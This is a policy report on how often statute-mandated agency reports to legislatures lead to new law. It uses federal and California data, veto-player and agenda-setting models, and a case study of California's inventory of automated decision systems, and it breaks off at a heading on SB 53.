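# Reports That Statutes Require Agencies to Send to Legislatures, and How Often They Lead to New Law

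## What a reporting mandate is and how a report reaches lawmakers

A reporting mandate is a provision in a statute that requires an agency, commission or other public body to look into a matter and send the legislature a report, once or at intervals. Legislatures often include such mandates in statutes, and lawmakers hope that some of the reports will lead to new law. The question here is how often they do and what makes it more likely.

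How often agency reports lead to new law matters for frontier AI transparency laws, the state laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set definitions and thresholds in statute, though the field changes within months, and both rely partly on later agency reports to keep the text current. If lawmakers seldom act on such reports, the text will become outdated and remain so.

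Reporting mandates are very common. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found 3,359 in the laws of the 115th Congress (2017–2018), more than half of them in four acts, two on spending and two on defence. The true number is higher, because the keyword search missed unusual wordings and excluded provisions that name no recipient in Congress. It also excluded requests that committees make in their written reports on bills. These requests do not have the force of law, as Marchsteiner (2021) explains in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress*, though agencies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the committee. This report counts only duties in statutes as reporting mandates.

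### Kinds of required report

The Congressional Research Service sorts reporting mandates into notifications, descriptive reports, plans, and studies or evaluations. Its examples have little in common except that they all go to Congress.

An official sends a notification to inform Congress of a decision shortly before or after taking it. Under the defence act for 2019, the Secretary of the Navy may waive a limit on how long a ship stays based overseas, but must give the defence committees written notice with the expected end date and the reasons. A descriptive report, or data report, gives facts and figures. A 2018 opioid law requires the Attorney General to report every year, for five years, how many reports of suspicious drug orders came in and what officials did about them. A plan describes future action. A 2017 act on veterans' education gave the Secretary of Veterans Affairs 180 days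 to submit a plan for changing the department's computer systems so that they could process education claims with little human involvement.

Studies are the most relevant to whether reports lead to new law, because Congress often asks for recommendations along with the analysis. For example, the 2019 defence act set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and required it to review advances in the field and report its findings and recommendations to Congress and the President. A recommendation report is one whose mandate requires the author to state whether or how the law should change.

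These categories can overlap. Another act of 2017, on veterans' appeals, requires the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to notify two committees "whenever" the Secretary concludes, from certain trial programmes, that the appeals system needs new legislation. This is formally a notification, but it is in substance a recommendation report, and one that may never be sent. A commission that reports to both Congress and the President may well mix proposals for statutes with proposals that an agency can carry out alone. Researchers have to separate the two kinds of proposal before they can calculate an adoption rate, which is the share of recommendations addressed to a legislature that it enacts.

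The Congressional Research Service did not publish how many of the 3,359 mandates called for recommendations. Many of the mandates are in spending acts, where notices about moving money are common, so probably only a minority call for recommendations.

### What reports are for besides new law

Many required reports would be useful even if no legislator ever drafted a bill from them. Most obviously, they let Congress monitor how officials use the discretion it gives them. Sometimes a report is also part of a compromise, in which members who disagree over whether to grant a power agree to grant it with a duty to report each use. The report is then a condition of a law already passed, and nobody need expect it to lead to another.

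The Congressional Research Service points out that a duty to keep Congress informed may discourage officials from steps that would provoke a legislative response. For example, a Navy Secretary who would have to defend a waiver before the defence committees may decide not to grant it. The mandate has then worked, but this deterrence is easy to miss in a count of notices or new laws because it produces neither.

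A mandate can also lead an agency to give a matter higher priority, and Congress sometimes adds pressure by restricting funds until the agency reports. The defence act for 2018 barred the Army from using more than half of that year's funds for upgrading the M113, an armoured vehicle, until the Secretary of the Army had submitted a strategy for the upgrade. Finally, a report that the agency publishes becomes a public record, open to journalists, courts and the agency's opponents as well as to legislators. Federal agencies do not always have to publish what they send to Congress, so some mandates require them to post the report online.

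Notifications and data reports therefore do not usually lead to new law, and the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the mandate was worth having. For a recommendation report, the lack of a new law is closer to a failure, though the agency may have studied the matter and rightly concluded that the law needs no change.

### The steps from mandate to law

For a report to end in a statute, six things have to happen, and at nearly every one a different person can stop it.

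1. The agency writes the report. It may lack the money, the staff or the data. California ordered a study of missing and murdered Indigenous people in 2020, with a deadline in 2025. As Henshaw (2026), in *California ordered a count of its missing Native people in 2020*, reported in late November, the state's Department of Justice now expects to deliver it this winter.
2. The agency files it. According to the California Law Revision Commission, an agency that misses the deadline still owes the report, but somebody has to notice the gap. Old duties also drop out of sight. In the California Legislature's *AB 1585* (2010), lawmakers had a long series of old entries struck from the official list of reports due. One was a set of recommendations from the Attorney General for specific changes to the state's firearms statutes, with a due date of June 2002. Congress has had a public collection of required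 reports since a law of December 2022, and GovInfo's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* page offers a table of those that came on time and those that came late. A report that no agency ever sent would not be in the collection.
3. A committee notices it. When an agency addresses a report to Congress as a whole, officers generally refer it to a single committee in each chamber, so other committees with an interest may never see it. The committee that does receive it may have no time for it.
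4. A legislator turns it into a bill. Agencies cannot introduce bills themselves, in Congress or in California. If the report gives only data, the legislator also has to work out what the bill should do.
5. Both houses pass the bill. A committee can vote it down, hold it, or let the session run out. Members can also amend it until little of the original proposal remains.
6. The governor or the President signs it. In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 892, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the Department of Technology had adopted a purchasing standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *SB 719* (2026) analysis records.

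The chance that a report leads to law can be low even when each of the six steps is likely to succeed. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about a quarter of reports would end in law (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice, the steps are not independent. A committee that badly wanted the report will press the agency for it and may have a bill half drafted when it arrives. A legislator can also settle on a bill first and cite the report afterwards, so a close match between a statute and a report's recommendations is weak evidence that the report caused the statute.

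### One report under California's rules

AB 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, required California's Department of Technology to inventory the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, buy or propose to use. These systems assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect, such as those about a person's housing, job, credit or health care. For each system, the department must describe the decision, the alternatives, the data and any safeguards. The first report was due on January 1, 2025, with another due every year after that, and the reports go to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law does not require the department to recommend anything, so this is a data report.

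California's *Government Code section 9795* requires an agency that owes a report to a committee, or to the members of a house generally, to send an electronic copy to three offices instead: the Legislative Counsel (whose lawyers draft bills for members), the Assembly's Chief Clerk and the Secretary of the Senate. The agency must include a summary of at most one page, and a state agency must also send that summary directly to every member of the house or houses concerned. Members receive the full report only if they specifically ask for it. The agency posts the report on its website, and the secretary or clerk notes its arrival in the journal of the house.

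That text dates from June 30, 2025. The 2010 version required agencies to send printed copies to the Secretary of the Senate and the Legislative Counsel, and it covered only reports to the members generally. Lawmakers had extended the rule to reports to committees by 2024, and they used a budget bill, AB 137, to drop the paper requirement, according to the amendment note to the California Legislature's *Government Code § 9795*. In January 2026, the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization still described the paper rule as existing law.

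Section 9795 covers only delivery and does not require a committee to read a report, hold a hearing or reply. Both houses pass reports on to committees. For example, the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) lists a Department of Justice report on gun shows, dated May 1, 2026, that went to the Committee on Public Safety. The committee's chair and members decide what to do next.

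California's *Government Code § 10231.5* (2010) also requires a bill that creates a reporting duty for a state agency to end that duty within four years of the bill taking effect. If the report is due every four years or less often, the limit is four years after its due date. The Legislative Counsel writes the end date into the draft bill unless the person who requested the draft directs otherwise. Lawmakers have not amended the section since adding it.

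A statute can override this rule with a few words. The California Legislature's *Government Code § 4216.23* uses the phrase "Notwithstanding Section 10231.5" to require the board that oversees digging near buried pipes and cables to report its activities and any recommendations every year, with no end date. For the inventory of automated systems, lawmakers chose an end date of January 1, 2029, which is four years after the first report was due but five years after AB 302 took effect.

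The duty to report ends on that date. An ordinary sunset clause ends a law, programme or agency unless the legislature renews it, which gives lawmakers a reason to act. The end date under section 10231.5 spares agencies from writing reports that nobody wants any more, but it puts no pressure on anyone to act on what the reports contain.

The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), came out in January 2025. Of the 204 agencies the department asked, 198 answered, and none reported a high-risk system. Although the inventory made no recommendations, by September its finding had been used as evidence in the debate over a different bill, AB 1018, which would regulate automated decisions more widely. Legislative staff thought the bill could cost state agencies, local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. CalMatters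 (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, contrasted that estimate with the department's finding that state agencies used no such systems. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the estimate also covers local agencies and the courts, which the inventory leaves out.

California's one-page summary in 2025 was poor evidence of the state's use of high-risk AI. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the state now counted six high-risk systems, including some it had failed to report the year before. A legislator who read only the 2025 summary would have seen little reason to draft a bill.

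Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced two bills on the subject in 2026. One of them, SB 1248, would have barred agencies from using an automated output as the sole basis for an adverse decision about services. Several labour groups opposed it, but the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, one of the inventory's two recipients, passed it 13 to 0, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1248* analysis. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, a holding list for costly bills. LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) page shows that the committee held it there on May 14.

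The other bill, SB 719, would only have extended the same report by three years, to January 1, 2032. When the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization took it up on January 13, nobody had registered support or opposition. The committee's staff repeated the finding of no high-risk systems, and Cabaldon's office argued that agencies would soon adopt such systems and that the Legislature should keep watch. Legislators later replaced the bill's whole text. According to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026) tracker, the version that became law on June 30, 2026, is about warning people inside a car when someone outside can track its location. Unless another bill extends it, the duty to report on automated systems ends on January 1, 2029.

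## What theory predicts about reports and legislative action

Legislators order reports for several reasons, some of which give no one cause to act on the findings. So the reason lawmakers ordered California's inventory of automated systems partly determines whether it was reasonable to expect a law to follow. Even when someone wants to act, a simple model of lawmaking suggests that the report has to persuade particular people.

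### Why legislators order reports

The obvious reason for legislators to require a report is to learn from an agency's staff, who usually know more about a technical subject than they do. But the agency may want a particular answer. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps of scholars. One assumes that officials systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to abandoning it. The other thinks oversight is enough to limit this problem.

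There is some reason to expect experts in government to hold strong views. Government pays less than private employers, so in a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, officials become experts only if they care about policy and expect some freedom to shape it. Magazinnik says in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lectures, that "there is no such thing as neutral competence." A legislature that asks an agency staffed by such experts for recommendations will probably get the ones they already favoured. A report that goes against the agency's known leanings should therefore persuade more people than one that confirms them.

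Legislators also order reports to keep watch on agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On police patrols, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, holding hearings and commissioning studies. With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and a right to challenge the agency, then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want re-election, and so want credit for fixing problems. They concluded that members prefer fire alarms, because outside groups do the looking and members can concentrate on what their constituents care about.

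A required report is a form of police-patrol oversight, so members have little reason to read it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites a similar point Morris Fiorina made in the 1980s, that oversight takes time and effort and brings few political rewards. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that congressional committees nevertheless spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, so this explanation is incomplete. But it does suggest that the reports that get attention will be those an interested group takes to a legislator. Publishing a report helps because it gives outside groups something to complain about.

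That should work less well in state governments than in the federal government. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, that watchdog groups follow them less closely, and that a shrinking state press covers them less.

The remaining reasons for requiring reports involve avoiding a decision. Members who cannot agree on a rule can order a study of it instead, which lets the rest of the bill go ahead. According to Pray's *Congressional Reporting Requirements*, Representative Lee Hamilton, who chaired a 1988 House review of reports on foreign aid, called reporting mandates "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member without the votes for a proposal. A mandate used this way has served its purpose when the bill passes, years before the report is due.

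If face-saving mandates are common, adoption rates are hard to interpret. Legislators settle the easy questions themselves and send the ones that divide them to an agency, so a low adoption rate may reflect the questions more than the quality of the reports. This selection effect makes it misleading to compare reports that dealt with different kinds of question. It is not clear how common face-saving mandates are. When President Clinton listed 400 reports as unnecessary or wasteful, committee leaders objected to so many that the repeal act of 1998 covered only 187. That is some evidence that such mandates are uncommon, since one would expect committees to drop them gladly once the quarrel was over. But committees may have objected simply because keeping a report that somebody else has to write takes them no work.

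Legislators may also use a report in ways that nobody planned when they ordered it. Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, argued in 1977 that officials rely on it less for solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". Scholars call this conceptual use. In instrumental use, a policymaker reads a report and acts on it directly. Conaway, who has worked on linking research with education policy, thinks this is probably far less common. In symbolic use, people cite research to support a position they already held, or point to a study in progress as a reason not to act yet.

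An adoption rate measures instrumental use, but not very well. It can include symbolic use among the successes, and it counts a report as a failure if the report changes how a committee thinks about a problem but the committee's bill, written six years later, is rather different from what the report recommended.

### Whom a report has to persuade

The standard way to work out whether a report that changes some minds will also change the law comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). The paper models a local bureau that puts a spending proposal to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, not with the budget they would like best, and the bureau can ask for as much as a majority will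 accept. In one example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve for the new one, and if the old one is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them thinks is too high.

Keith Krehbiel and others applied the same reasoning to legislatures. The fallback becomes the default outcome, the law that will apply if the legislature passes nothing, and the voters become veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before the law can change.

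For example, suppose that a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and that current law is at 4. The governor's ideal is 3 and the legislature's is 7. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. The legislature makes the proposal, and for now it cannot override a veto. Current law is 1 away from the governor's ideal, so the governor will sign anything between 2 and 4. The legislature only wants to go above 4, so no change can pass, even though both sides would prefer a different law.

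More generally, a governor with ideal *g* who faces a default of *d* will accept anything between *d* and 2*g* − *d*, the point just as far from *g* on the other side. The legislature picks the point in that range closest to its own ideal. The table shows the result for five cases, assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that someone who is indifferent votes yes.

| Case | Default outcome | Governor's ideal | Legislature's ideal | Governor accepts | Resulting law |
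|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 to 4 | 4 (no change) |
| Report moves both | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Report moves only the legislature | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 to 4 | 4 (no change) |
| Report moves only the governor | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Sunset clause, no report | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 |

If a report moves both ideals up by 2, the result is a law at 6. If it moves only the governor's ideal, the result is also 6, so the legislature's change of mind makes no difference in this example. If it moves only the legislature's, nothing passes. A report's effect depends on whether it persuades the veto player who was blocking the change, so a report that only gives a bill's supporters more reasons to support it should have little effect.

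The report must also move the governor past a threshold before the law changes. If it moves the governor from 3 to 4, the governor has changed position considerably but now likes current law exactly as it is, so nothing passes. Beyond 4, the law moves two points for every point the governor moves, until it reaches the legislature's ideal. Many reports could therefore persuade people without changing the law.

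If the legislature can override a veto, a report can also succeed by persuading enough members to vote for an override. Kiewiet and McCubbins's *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* analyses annual spending bills, where two-thirds of each chamber can override the President. The member whose vote completes the two-thirds matters as much as the President does. In the example, if that member's ideal is 5, the legislature can pass a law at 6 even if the governor objects, so a report that moves the member's ideal from 3 to 5 is enough for the law to pass.

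Kiewiet and McCubbins also tested the model's implication that a President can use the veto to hold spending down but not to push it up, because Congress knows that a President who wants more money for an agency will still prefer its bill to a stopgap with less money. They found strong support for this in 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War. Applied to reports, the model suggests that a governor who comes to want more regulation than the legislature does cannot use the veto to get a stricter law.

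### What an expiry date changes

In the last row of the table, nobody has learned anything, but a sunset clause has changed the default outcome from 4 to 0. The governor, whose ideal is still 3, would now rather have any policy up to 6 than no law. The legislature proposes 6 and the governor signs, which is the same outcome as with the persuasive report.

The effect of reports is hard to measure because legislatures often order a review of a law or agency shortly before it expires. If they then enact what the review recommends, the expiry date may be the only reason they acted.

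There is fairly direct evidence that changing the default changes the outcome. Before 1987, Oregon school districts that asked voters for money often had a default of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this guarantee sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default. The study concerns school budgets and local voters, so it is only suggestive about governors and regulation.

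A sunset bill in the US Senate in 1976 would have required Congress to reauthorise programmes at least every five years, to weed out the useless ones. Romer and Rosenthal argued that the threat of a zero budget might instead strengthen agencies whose programmes most members wanted to keep. Members too busy to review a programme properly would approve a generous budget rather than let it close. An expiry date helps whoever writes the renewal bill, and they may not be the people who wanted the review.

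In the example, the law ends up at 6 because the legislature makes the final offer. Suppose instead that the governor can convincingly promise to sign only a renewal at 3. The legislature would rather have 3 than 0, so it agrees, and the rule ends up weaker than before.

The legislature also probably would not let the law lapse, because that would leave it 7 away from its ideal and the governor only 3 away. Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the same problem in Congress. If no spending bill passes in time, an agency's funding technically falls to zero, but hardly anybody wants that, so the threat is not credible. Congress instead passes a stopgap, usually at the previous year's rate or at the lower figure in the pending bills. A short extension of an expiring rule likewise puts the default back at 4, so the governor can again refuse anything stricter. If everybody expects extensions, an expiry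 date will produce regular votes but little change in the law.

Sometimes the law does lapse by accident. This cannot happen in the example, because both sides know each other's ideals and both prefer 6 to 0. But suppose the legislature wrongly believes the governor's ideal is 3.5 and proposes 7. The governor's true ideal is 4 away from that proposal and 3 away from no law, so the governor vetoes it. If there is no time for another bill, the law lapses. Such refusals also occur in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, which formally models bargaining between two sides that do not know everything about each other. Even the best offer one side can make has some chance of being rejected.

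The default doesn't have to be zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins mention that if Congress does not act, American farm price supports revert to levels in a 1938 act, far above the existing ones. With a default of 10 in the example, the governor would accept a law at 7, the legislature's ideal, because a failure to agree would leave the rule too strict for both sides instead of abolishing it. A legislature that fears losing a law can still give it an expiry date, provided it also includes a stricter fallback.

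### A chair who controls the agenda

So far this section has treated the legislature as a single actor. In practice, a committee chair can often keep a bill from reaching a vote, which makes the chair another veto player.

Suppose a report has moved both ideals and the governor would sign a law at 6. The chair will let the bill through only if 6 is at least as good for the chair as the present 4, so the chair's own ideal must be 5 or higher. A chair whose ideal is 4 can leave the bill off the calendar.

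With a sunset clause, the chair has to choose between 6 and 0, and one whose ideal is 3 or higher will prefer 6. The expiry date therefore leads a moderately reluctant chair to accept 6, but it helps a hostile chair weaken or end the law. A chair whose ideal is 1 will block any renewal above 2, and one whose ideal is 0 can end the law by doing nothing. If the law were permanent, neither could do more than keep it at 4.

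Other members can fight back, and Kiewiet and McCubbins note that Congress has punished committees that abused their powers too often. But control of the agenda may be worth even more than the example implies. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a legislature in which the person who controls the agenda makes a series of proposals, each based on the result of the last vote. Under fairly general conditions, that person gets their preferred outcome whatever the law was at the start, even though the members voting can foresee what will happen. A governor who can veto every bill could still keep the law at its default, so the result applies mainly to votes inside the chamber. In those votes, the chair's views may matter more than either the report or the expiry date.

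### Time, attention and lobbying

Rosenthal himself later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (2012), that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict anything with it, researchers have to know what everyone wants, what the rules are, how far ahead the voters look and what each person knows. The example specifies all of this, but for a real bill, researchers often have to infer the policy a governor most wants from what the governor signed, which makes it easy to explain any result after the fact.

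The model also leaves out time limits, so any bill that everyone would accept gets a vote and passes. Real legislators run out of time, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists limited bandwidth, competing demands, urgent requests and outside shocks among the things that keep issues off the agenda. A bill at 6 that the governor would sign may fail because the session ends while legislators are still arguing about the budget.

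John Kingdon's 1984 work on the US federal government addresses this problem of attention by describing three "streams" that run largely independently: problems that people notice, policy solutions that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. An issue has a good chance of reaching the agenda only when the three come together for a short period, called a "policy window", and somebody takes advantage of it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close unused, and that a solution may have to exist before the window opens, because attention tends to move on before anybody can develop one.

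A finished report can supply that solution, but one that legislators order in response to a scandal may arrive long after they have lost interest. California's study of missing and murdered Indigenous people is still unfinished after six years.

Some windows open on a schedule, and Kingdon gave the renewal of expiring legislation as an example. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett 1998) looked for such regularity in Canada by counting how often six issues, including acid rain and capital punishment, came up in Parliament between 1977 and 1992. If windows opened at random, the counts should have shown no regular pattern, but all six rose and fell in fairly strong cycles. Mentions of acid rain, for instance, had yearly and half-yearly cycles. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because members may discuss an issue without legislating on it and Parliament's own timetable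 could produce some of the cycles. Still, a report due a few months before a law expires probably has a better chance of leading to new law than one due on an arbitrary date.

Expiry dates might therefore work either because legislators will lose the law if they don't act or just because the date puts the subject on the calendar. If the calendar matters more, a compulsory hearing on a fixed date should do about as much good as an expiry date, with no risk of losing the law. If that risk matters more, a hearing alone should achieve little, and so should an expiry date that legislators routinely extend. Neither hearings nor expiry dates will help much if nobody in charge is interested. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended a sunset review law but warned that its success would depend on the commitment of leaders and participants.

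The model also omits lobbying. In the example, only a report changes anyone's ideal, but companies and campaigners also try to persuade governors. If a report moves the governor from 3 to 5 and an industry then persuades the governor to move back to 4, nothing passes, and an observer would conclude that the report had persuaded no one. Lobbyists can also help a report by bringing it to a legislator who would not otherwise have read it. According to Hall and Miler (2008), scholars understand formal procedures for controlling agencies far better than they understand why an individual legislator intervenes, and the procedures sometimes fail unless a legislator does.

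## How many required reports are delivered and read

California's records suggest that agencies deliver fewer than half of the reports they owe and that only about one in twelve arrives on time. Both figures probably understate how well the agencies comply.

### California's register

California's Office of Legislative Counsel keeps a public register of the reports that state and local agencies must file, with a due date and a filing date for each. The office does not calculate the share filed, but CalMatters did so from the register in December 2024. Of the 867 reports due between January 1 and December 9 that year, agencies had filed 70 on time (about 8%) and 68 late, for a total of 138 (16%).

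An earlier CalMatters analysis, covering the year to February 2024, found that 1,118 reports were due, including about 230 that the law required from several agencies at once. More than 70% of the reports due were missing, and about half of those filed were late. CalMatters described the results of its two analyses as consistent, but the filing rate may have fallen by almost half from the earlier one to the later one. It is unclear why, or whether California is typical of the states.

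Each count includes only reports filed by the date of the count, so a report due on December 1 and filed in January would count as missing in a December count. The final filing rate must be somewhat higher, but it is hard to determine from the register because the office removes a one-off report from the site a year after its due date, even if the agency filed it late.

Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but not filed them properly with the Legislative Counsel. Nobody knows how many did this. The rules at the time required copies for three separate offices, so an agency that sent its report only to the committee that wanted it would look delinquent in the register, even though the legislators who wanted the report had received it. The register also lists a report as filed whether or not any legislator opens it.

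A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told CalMatters that agencies can prioritize a report when legislative staff say they need it urgently for a decision. If agencies do this, the missing reports are disproportionately ones nobody was waiting for, and the December 2024 figure of 84% missing overstates what legislators lost.

### When a late report matters

Sometimes legislators are waiting for a report that arrives too late. Assemblymember Tom Lackey wrote a 2016 law that exempted some agricultural vehicles from inspection and required the California Highway Patrol to report on the effects by January 1, 2022. The Highway Patrol finished the report in October 2021 but did not release it to legislators until August 2022, one day after they passed Lackey's bill to renew the exemption. Lackey told CalMatters that the report could have changed the bill. The renewed exemption also expires,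 so he expected the Legislature to have to deal with the subject a third time.

The deadline was well timed for the renewal vote, but a delay after the report was written wasted that advantage. To explain the delay, the Highway Patrol said that some reports need additional review.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislators on the budget, said in 2023 that reports on wildfire and forest resilience funding had missed their statutory deadlines and were much less useful for decisions as a result. In June of that year, Helen Kerstein, an analyst at the office, testified that it is hard to hold an effective oversight hearing without the reports.

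Other late reports matter less. A 2016 law let counties mail every voter a ballot and replace neighbourhood polling places with voting centres, and it required the Secretary of State to report on each election held this way within six months. The reports on the 15 counties that used the system in 2020 did not appear until 2022, which an official blamed on a shortage of staff. Other counties could not use them to decide whether to join, but many were deciding on other grounds, and a 2021 law had meanwhile given every voter in the state a ballot by mail.

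### Reports nobody needs any more

Some of the missing reports are no loss. In 2010, the California Legislature passed AB 1585, which removed old entries from the register. One was for a plan, due in December 1997, to reduce the reserves of the board that licenses engineers and land surveyors. Another, from the Budget Act of 1990, was for quarterly figures on the number of licensed Smog Check stations.

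The struck entries also included recommendation reports that might have led to law. Lawmakers had asked for a state food and nutrition policy by the end of 1998, proposals for changing hazardous waste fees by June 1999, and findings and recommendations on online political practices, including "cyberfraud", by September 2002. The act does not record which of these reports agencies had delivered. Striking an unfiled report from the register raises the filing rate without any change in delivery.

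AB 1585 also required the Legislative Counsel to keep removing "obsolete" reports. It defined them as unfiled reports with a due date four or more years "after the initial report is submitted", which is hard to apply to a report that no agency ever submitted. The current text, the California Legislature's *Government Code section 10242.5*, omits this category, and the Legislative Counsel now removes only duplicates and reports that a statute names.

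Agencies have suggested eliminating more reports. *Legislative Reports Proposed For Elimination* (2012), from the California Governor's Office, lists a report on a 2007 transfer of money for guarding and transporting prisoners who needed medical care. The state no longer distributed the money that way, so there was nothing left to report.

The Assembly's Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review introduced AB 1585. According to CalMatters, the committee held one oversight hearing in 2022 and three in 2023 before the Speaker disbanded it and gave its duties to a budget subcommittee. No single office in California seems to be responsible for making sure agencies file their required reports.

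### Congress's attempts to keep track

Congress has had similar trouble for much longer. GAO's *Analysis of Requirements for Recurring Reports to the Congress* (1980) counted 2,039 recurring reporting mandates, of which only 14 appeared to overlap. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) put the number at 2,680. Agencies produced about 4,000 reports a year to meet these mandates and estimated the cost at more than $80 million.

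Nobody could tell whether all the reports arrived. The Clerk of the House had a list of reports due to Congress as a whole and checked them off as they came in. The Senate logged arrivals but had no list of what was due. Some agencies sent reports straight to committees, and neither the Clerk nor the Senate recorded those.

GAO checked whether 1,132 reports due in fiscal 1979 reached the House on time. It found that 78% were more than 30 days late and half were more than 180 days late. GAO's breakdown has no separate category for reports that never came. GAO partly blamed vague deadlines in some mandates, such as "from time to time" or "whenever appropriate".

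GAO recommended a system for listing and tracking reports, sending them to the right people and finding out whether anyone used them. It later closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO had decided to stop maintaining its own database of mandates, which it would have needed for any follow-up.

The number of mandates kept rising, to about 3,300 in fiscal 1986. Two years earlier, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, had asked agencies which reports Congress could do without. OMB sent Congress 240 proposals, but the Congressional Reports Elimination Act of 1986 changed or rescinded only 23 of the requirements.

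GAO's *Congressional Reports* (1988) found that officials at the five agencies it reviewed had not asked the relevant committees whether they still wanted the reports before proposing to drop them. The agencies also justified most of the proposals poorly or not at all. One agency proposed dropping a report because its information would appear in another report, which the agency was also proposing to drop.

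| Justification, in GAO's judgement | Proposals | Share Congress accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 10% |
| Inadequate | 135 | 6% |
| Adequate | 7 | 71% |

The 71% represents five proposals. Agencies may also have found it easiest to justify dropping reports that were obviously useless, so the figure is weak evidence that better arguments would have persuaded the committees to drop the rest.

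*Reexamination of Agency Reporting Requirements* (Brass 2012) describes a 1995 act that set the periodic reports on a 1993 list to end after four years, with numerous exceptions, unless lawmakers chose to keep them. Under the earlier acts, reports had continued unless Congress ended them. A short extension moved the cut-off to May 2000.

At least 13 laws between 1999 and 2008 restored some of the reports. One of these laws exempted every report on the federal budget, because a Senate committee thought it impractical to sort through the list. Still, many periodic reports appear never to have been restored, which fits the theory that changing what happens by default matters more than making a better argument.

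The 1995 act is also a rough test of whether anyone wanted the reports, since the people who did had to get them restored. Nobody knows how many reports ended for good, or how many of them agencies had been sending before the act. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill's more than 200 specific repeals and changes to save only about $2 million a year, partly because agencies were already not complying with some of the mandates. Restoration could also be slow. A federal committee on oil pollution research had no duty to report for 30 months and skipped one of its biennial reports.

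Since January 2011, the GPRA Modernization Act has required most executive agencies to review their reports to Congress every year. Each agency must list the reports, consult the committees that receive them, and identify a minimum share (10% in the first year) as outdated or duplicative. The President's budget is supposed to list the candidates for elimination.

The consultation is meant to prevent what happened in 1986, although the act has agencies send their lists to OMB before they consult anyone. Congress must still pass a law to end a statutory report, so reports again continue by default. Agencies also don't have to publish their lists.

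A bill to revise the process for reexamining reporting requirements passed both chambers as part of different packages, but it had not become law when the Congressional Research Service published *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* in December 2024. The bill would have required agencies to publicly identify the recurring reports they had "submitted". The Service noted that this wording might leave out reports an agency was failing to send.

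The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, a December 2022 law, requires agencies to send many of their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) for its public collection. In its guide for agencies, GPO tells them to do this between 30 and 60 days after a report goes to Congress, so outside groups may have to wait a month or two before they can raise concerns about what it says.

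GPO's collection opened in December 2023 with 128 reports. By 2026 it had more than 1,000, from 90 agencies, twice as many reports as 18 months before. But if agencies still produced 4,000 reports a year, as they did in 1980, they would have sent Congress more than 8,000 since the collection opened. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the act does not cover every required report, as GPO's *About Congressionally Mandated Reports* notes. The rest could be reports that agencies sent to Congress but not to GPO, or reports that they never wrote, and there is no way to tell which from the collection.

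### Who reads the reports that arrive

There is little direct evidence about who reads these reports. GAO wrote in 1981 that it had not tried to assess how much Congress used the information, and it found that nobody was monitoring that use.

In California, some lawmakers and consultants told CalMatters that they do not often use the register, perhaps because it is unreliable. They get reports through their committees or ask the agency, the Legislative Analyst or the state auditor. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's office has its own system for tracking her bills. While researching a bill on child abuse, Lackey's legislative director found that the only available copy of one report was on paper at the State Library.

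If legislators get reports through these channels, counts of downloads from the register or an agency's website would miss many of the readers who matter. They would also count every reader equally, although one committee consultant who drafts a bill from a report affects the law more than hundreds of other readers.

The strongest evidence that some committees value their reports is that they resisted losing them in 1986 and again after the 1995 act. But a committee can want to keep receiving a report in case something goes wrong, even if it doesn't read the report closely.

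### The two agencies that report under SB 53

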